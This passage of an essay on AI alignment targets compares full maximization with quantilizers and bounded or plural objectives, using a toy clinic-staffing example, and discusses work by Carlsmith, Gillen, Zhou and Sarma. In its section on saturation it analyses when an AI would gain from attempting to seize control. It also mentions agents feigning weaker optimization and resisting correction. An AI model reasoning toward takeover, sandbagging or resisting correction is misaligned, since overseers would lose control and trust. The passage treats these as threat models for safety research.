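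The threshold objective also ranks those 15 first, but it scores the remaining 51 as equally bad, and six of those have no cleaning. Seven random picks from the 51 add, on average, 7 · 6/51 = 0.82 with no cleaning, so the chance is (5 + 0.82)/22 = 26.5%.

Replacing a + b with maximin makes no difference under full maximization, but it lowers the risk by 22 points under the quantilizer. A maximizer chooses only the most balanced roster, with five hours of each task, while the quantilizer may also choose rosters such as three hours of patients, three of calls and four of cleaning. The threshold objective makes a large difference even under full maximization, because its score stops rising once the threshold is met.

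Saturation works partly by limiting optimization strength. Since 15 rosters meet the threshold, maximizing the threshold objective takes only 2.1 bits of optimization, compared with 6.0 for maximin and 2.6 for a + b. An AI with this objective gains nothing by being more selective. But the difference in bits doesn't explain all the differences in risk in the table, because a + b takes half a bit more than the threshold objective and triples the risk.

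It is also impossible to say how much each factor contributes, because the split depends on which one changes first. Going from a maximizer of a + b to a quantilizer with the threshold lowers the risk by 73.5 points. If the designers restrain the AI first, restraint accounts for 50 of those points and format for 23.5. If they change the format first, format accounts for 66.7 and restraint for 6.9.

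Restraint can even do harm when the objective covers cleaning. With a bonus of 2 for at least one hour of cleaning, a maximizer of a + b always cleans. The quantilizer keeps the ten rosters with one hour of cleaning, then fills its other 12 places at random from the 20 rosters tied for second place, 11 of which have no cleaning. It therefore skips cleaning 30% of the time, nearly twice as often as the random baseline. A bonus of 4 reduces this to zero, because 27 rosters with cleaning then outrank all those without it, enough to fill all 22 places. The quantilizer therefore needs a larger bonus than the maximizer to ensure that it always cleans.

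## What this means for plural and bounded alignment targets

An *alignment target* is whatever designers want an AI's behavior to serve, such as one person's instructions, a measure of human welfare or a list of separate values. Researchers disagree about whether it should be one measure of value or several. Optimization strength and objective format both affect how often the clinic goes uncleaned, so neither choice is enough by itself to make an AI safe or dangerous.

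### Two bad inferences

A target with several values is not necessarily safe, because the values may not keep each other in check. At the clinic, separate scores for patients and calls did not protect cleaning. An AI with a single score also need not be fanatical, meaning that it will sacrifice everything else for a slight gain in one thing. For example, an AI that maximizes a + b plus a bonus of 2 for cleaning follows a single score and cleans every day. A strict priority order is a plural format, but it is fanatical by definition.

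Some people hope to avoid extreme behavior by using many AIs with one goal each instead of one AI with many goals. Suppose ten clinics each use their own AI, and the AIs put different weights on patients and calls. If all ten AIs maximize their goals and none of those goals includes cleaning, all ten clinics end up dirty. Rival AIs might restrain each other, for example by reporting a dirty clinic to an inspector. This would help by limiting each AI's options, and it could work even if all ten had the same goal.

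### What designers can check

A plural target can add safety by covering more of what people value, by saturating (so that further gains add little or nothing to the score), or by ruling out certain options whatever their score. Designers can test for each of these properties.

Designers can test a target's coverage by comparing two plans that differ only in something people value. If the staff could spend four spare hours either cleaning or sitting idle, the target a + b is the same in both cases, so it omits cleaning. Thinking of cleaning in the first place is harder than running this test. Hard optimization in a simulation can help, because an optimizer tends to drive omitted values to their minimum, where people are more likely to notice what is missing.

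Designers can test for saturation by increasing one quantity, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the gain in score shrinks to zero. They should repeat the test with realistic uncertainty, because the clinic's AI kept adding hours when some of them could fail, even though its goal was capped.

The more plans an AI considers, the more accurate the check enforcing a veto must be. Suppose a checker wrongly passes one forbidden plan in 1,000, its mistakes are independent, and every forbidden plan scores higher than any permitted one. An AI that considers ten forbidden plans has a 1% chance of finding one that passes. That chance rises to 63% with 1,000 forbidden plans and to nearly 100% with 10,000. Yet the same checker would look nearly perfect in a test on 200 plans.

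### Value fragility

*Value fragility* is the claim that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leads to a future with almost no value. Yudkowsky supports it with examples in which one value is missing. An AI whose values did not include a dislike of boredom, for instance, might fill the future with a single highly optimized experience, repeated forever.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* uses the extremal form of Goodhart's law to reconstruct a general argument for the claim. Extreme optimization searches so many options that a slightly wrong utility function stops being correlated with the true one. The option that scores highest on the wrong function is then worth no more, on average, than a random arrangement of matter.

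Carlsmith does not consider this airtight, because it leaves open when and why the correlation breaks down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results on heavy-tailed errors give a partial answer. They imply that value fragility depends on the kind of error as well as the strength of the search.

Carlsmith also points out that the argument isn't limited to AI. Two people who both want to fill the universe with pleasure, but define pleasure slightly differently, would each see the other's ideal future as nearly worthless. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people can trust only their own current values. Carlsmith doesn't hold that view, and suggests that the degree of conflict between human values could be evidence about how fragile value is with AIs. The extension to humans is a good reason to doubt the strongest version of the claim, but it doesn't refute it, since a person with unlimited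 power might be dangerous too.

Some pairs of values don't conflict even under extreme optimization. The future a paperclip maximizer would create fully satisfies someone who only wants at least one paperclip to exist. Carlsmith asks whether, if people conflict less because their values saturate, designers could make an AI's values saturate too.

Suppose an AI maximizes a weighted sum of two groups' satisfaction. The first group's satisfaction rises in proportion to its share of all resources, reaching 1 when it has everything. The second group's reaches 1 with only 1% of resources. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, giving the second group its 1% lowers the first group's weighted score by 0.009 and raises the second's by 0.1, so the AI does it. The AI would do the same if the second group's weight were anything above about 1%, so even a large error in the weights need not change this choice.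 If both groups' satisfaction rose in proportion to resources, the group with the smaller weight would get nothing.

Saturation also affects whether an AI has reason to seize control. Suppose an AI values its ideal future at 1 and a failed attempt to seize control at 0. If its goals saturate early, it might value a future in which people stay in charge at 0.99. It then gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 99%. An AI with open-ended goals might value the same future at 0.01, so a chance of success just over 1% would be enough. Bounded goals offer much less protection against an AI that is practically certain to succeed.

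### Accuracy at a given strength

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses everyday proxies such as test scores for education and step counts for health, and suggests that the harm from maximizing them is a problem for applying decision theory. The accuracy a proxy needs depends on how hard the agent optimizes it.

Jeremy Gillen's 2023 post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* makes the connection precise. Let U(x) be the score the target gives plan x and V(x) its true value, both between 0 and 1. Let k be the average size of the gap between U and V for plans drawn from the baseline. A quantilizer multiplies no plan's probability by more than 1/q, so the average gap for the plans it chooses is at most k/q. It follows that

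average true value ≥ average score − k/q

To lose no more than 0.05 to errors, the designers need k ≤ 0.05 · q. Each additional bit of optimization halves the error they can tolerate.

They can also choose q to suit their target. Suppose the baseline's plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The top share q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true value is 1 − q/2 − k/q. This is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k).

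| Average error of the target (k) | Best q | Bits of optimization | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.99 |

In this example, the designers have to cut the error to a quarter before one more bit of optimization is worthwhile.

Full maximization is the limiting case. If the baseline chooses evenly among N plans, a maximizer that picks one of them has q = 1/N, and the guarantee is useful only if the average error k is below 1/N. With a trillion plans, k would have to be less than one part in a trillion. For such an agent, the claim that a target must be exactly right is close to true.

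The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the plans the agent keeps. If high-scoring plans were no more prone to error than others, the average loss would be at most k for every q. Because of Goodhart's law, real situations usually fall between these two cases.

Gillen's version replaces the single score with a range of plausible values for each plan. In his toy examples, the best q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as information about the target improved. Sometimes the best rule also avoided the highest-scoring plans because their estimates were too noisy.

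The designers also have to know how accurate their target is. Gillen cites a theoretical upper limit of about 16% on the error of a program that recognizes handwritten digits, but its actual error is around 1.8%. In the example above, designers who knew only that k was at most 0.16 would choose q = 0.57 and could guarantee a true value of 0.43. If they knew k was 0.018, they would choose q = 0.19 and could guarantee 0.81. Fresh test data give tighter estimates, but only for situations that resemble the tests. Gillen acknowledges this, and also that a trained agent might pretend to optimize less hard than it does.

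Gillen now says on his author page that most of his writing from before mid-2023 does not represent his current views on how difficult alignment is. The inequality holds regardless, but the post is not good evidence that he still expects the method to work on powerful systems.

The required accuracy also depends on whether people can correct the AI. Carlsmith notes that the strictest standard applies to an imagined agent that arranges the whole future without accepting human input, a standard most people would fail too. If the clinic's manager can overrule the AI each week, the target only needs to be accurate enough that people can repair a week of mistakes. This relies on the AI accepting correction, which a capable agent with a wrong target may have reason to resist.

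### What mildness costs

Critics of mild optimization can object that a less optimized result is a worse one. How much worse depends on how value is distributed among the plans. If it is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a random plan from the top tenth is worth 0.95 on average, so mild optimization gives up very little value. But if the chance that a research plan is worth more than s falls as 1/s², the top tenth of plans are worth 3.2 times the overall average, and the top millionth are worth 1,000 times the average. The objection is therefore much stronger for something like drug discovery than for staff rosters, where it is weak.

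Heavy tails in the true value also make hard selection safer if the score's errors have thinner tails, so designers may be able to allow more optimization where mild optimization gives up the most value. But they would have to know how heavy both tails are, and the calculation leaves out harm that the score doesn't measure.

Another objection is that competition rewards decisive agents. Suppose half of all clinics use a maximizer, which provides ten hours of service a day, and half use the quantilizer with q = 1/3, which provides 9.5. Patients can see the hours but not the cleaning, and each clinic grows in proportion to its hours. The clinics with maximizers then grow about 5% faster a year, and after 14 years they are twice as large as the clinics with quantilizers. With the more careful staff baseline, the quantilizer provides 8.6 hours, and the clinics with maximizers are twice as large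 after five years.

Competitive pressure is real, but it also affects plural targets. An AI with a bonus for cleaning provides nine hours of service, so its clinics would grow more slowly than clinics using the quantilizer, which provides 9.5. Competition is therefore not a reason to prefer plural targets to mild optimization. It also stops favoring the maximizer once patients learn about infections and leave. Competitive pressure is most dangerous when the harm arrives late or falls on people who aren't customers.

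A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* worried that developers would always be tempted to allow slightly more optimization, because each increase does little damage until one crosses a threshold. Gillen replied that calculating q instead of setting it by hand might reduce the temptation. This is only a partial answer, because a company that wants a smaller q can argue for a lower estimate of k.

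### Reasons for plural targets that don't depend on extremes

Plural targets may be worthwhile even if they do nothing to prevent extreme outcomes. One reason is that people disagree. Suppose three managers rank the clinic's tasks differently:

- Patients, then calls, then cleaning
- Calls, then cleaning, then patients
- Cleaning, then patients, then calls

Two of the three people rank patients above calls, two rank calls above cleaning, and two rank cleaning above patients, so no single ranking can agree with every majority. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that disagreement among the people who rate AI outputs can reflect expertise or culture, and that averaging their ratings can remove information the AI needs. A plural target can preserve the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide how to settle it because the AI has to choose a roster.

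Some values may also be impossible to compare. Someone may be unable to rank a meaningful job against a better-paid one. If the two were exactly equal in value, an extra $10 a year would decide the choice, but it usually doesn't. A scalar objective cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and any addition breaks a tie. A partial ranking can represent it by leaving the two jobs unranked.

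Separate scores also make decisions easier to explain and revise. If the clinic records only a total of 10, that could mean ten hours of patients or ten hours of calls. If the manager later decides that calls should count double, the patient roster would score 10 and the call roster 20, but the old records don't show which roster was used. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that receives separate rewards can also learn about goals it isn't currently pursuing, so it can adapt almost immediately when people's priorities change.

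Plural targets also have drawbacks. According to Vamplew and colleagues, games between agents with a single payoff each always have a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone, but games with several payoffs per agent may not have one and may also lack stable coalitions. Zhou and colleagues warn that separate scores may create a false sense of precision about qualities that are hard to measure, such as fairness.

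### Constraints that depend on context

Zhou and colleagues also resist the strength view, since they attribute many failures of advanced AI to choosing the wrong objective and not merely to scale or capability. For example, a request to summarize a document is harmless if the user owns it but raises privacy concerns if it contains someone else's data. They propose that an AI first work out which objectives and constraints apply in the context, then discard every action that breaks a constraint and choose the best of the rest. The possible actions include asking a question, refusing and referring the matter to a person, so the AI always has alternatives to answering.

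The rule prevents the AI from violating privacy to give a more helpful answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can't reproduce this rule if its scores ignore the context. Suppose summarizing a document scores 9 for helpfulness and declining scores 2, whoever owns the document. Any weights will then favor the same action for the user's own document and for someone else's, so the AI gets one of the two cases wrong.

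Scalar scores can work once they include whatever activates the constraint. If summarizing a document containing someone else's data loses the AI 100 points, it declines when it should. The proof is therefore about whether the scores cover what activates the constraint, not how many scores there are.

Zhou and colleagues also define when a single metric is good enough. It must rank actions much as people would, and an AI that maximizes it must rarely break a constraint, even under stress tests. The clinic shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose the staff skip cleaning one day in a hundred, and a day without cleaning is worse than any day with it. If we draw two rosters at random from the staff's habits, a + b ranks them correctly 97.7% of the time, excluding ties, but an AI that maximizes a + b never cleans.

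Their definition therefore already tests the metric at full optimization strength, and they cite Gao and colleagues' experiments, so their position is closer to the strength view than it first appears. Their own rule searches for the best action among those that pass the constraints, so the checks need the very low error rates in the veto example above. Using a quantilizer to choose among those actions would allow higher error rates. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments, and they acknowledge that the component that identifies the context could become an unreliable proxy.

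### Whether optimizing systems can follow norms

Radha Sarma's 2026 paper *Agency and Architectural Limits* takes the more radical position that no system built entirely on optimization can be bound by norms, whatever its scale. Sarma distinguishes rules, which forbid particular outputs, from norms, such as not asserting things without evidence, which apply even in situations nobody foresaw. To follow norms, a system must treat some boundaries as impossible to trade away and have an alarm that halts it when it approaches one. The alarm can't be another calculation, because a faulty system would be using its own faulty machinery to check itself, and any further checker would need a checker too. Sarma compares the alarm to the pain that makes people pull a hand off a hot stove without deliberating.

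In Sarma's example of a boundary that fails, factual accuracy is worth 100 points and user satisfaction 10, and the system will sacrifice accuracy whenever doing so yields 101 points of satisfaction. This is correct if satisfaction can rise without limit. If satisfaction can never earn more than 50 points, the system never gains by sacrificing accuracy, so saturation protects the boundary without any alarm.

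Sarma also rejects priority orders, arguing that the point where the system switches from its first goal to its second implies a hidden exchange rate. This is true if the first goal has a threshold. A strict order has no such point, but it can be useless when outcomes are uncertain, as it was for the AI that cleaned for ten hours. Designers who rank outcomes do face this dilemma, but they can avoid it by using a rule about the AI's own actions instead.

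The argument is weakest where it infers how a system works from how it was trained. The proof covers systems in which every step maximizes an objective. Sarma accepts that evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making them maximizers of it, and that people can override their reward signals. Training could likewise produce a neural network that does not maximize anything when it runs. A language model usually samples each token from a distribution that training shaped, without using the reward model. This need not involve any search for the highest reward, though Sarma treats it as optimization with some randomness. Evidence that language models fail erratically and don't always follow one ranking also counts against treating them as pure maximizers.

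Sarma dismisses filters that block certain outputs as external management rather than real governance by norms. The difference often doesn't matter for preventing extreme outcomes. If a filter rejects every roster without cleaning, the clinic stays clean whatever the AI's inner workings. The difference does matter when no filter exists because nobody foresaw the problem, but Sarma's alarm would also have to detect unforeseen violations, and the paper doesn't explain how. Pain, for comparison, gives no immediate warning of many injuries, including most radiation exposure. Sarma also holds that outside observers could establish that a system lacks the alarm but never that it has one, so designers could not verify its presence as they can test coverage, saturation or a veto.

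Independently of the proof, Sarma warns that reviewers who have to approve AI outputs quickly tend to check only whether the outputs look right, so a veto that relies on them is likely to have a high error rate.
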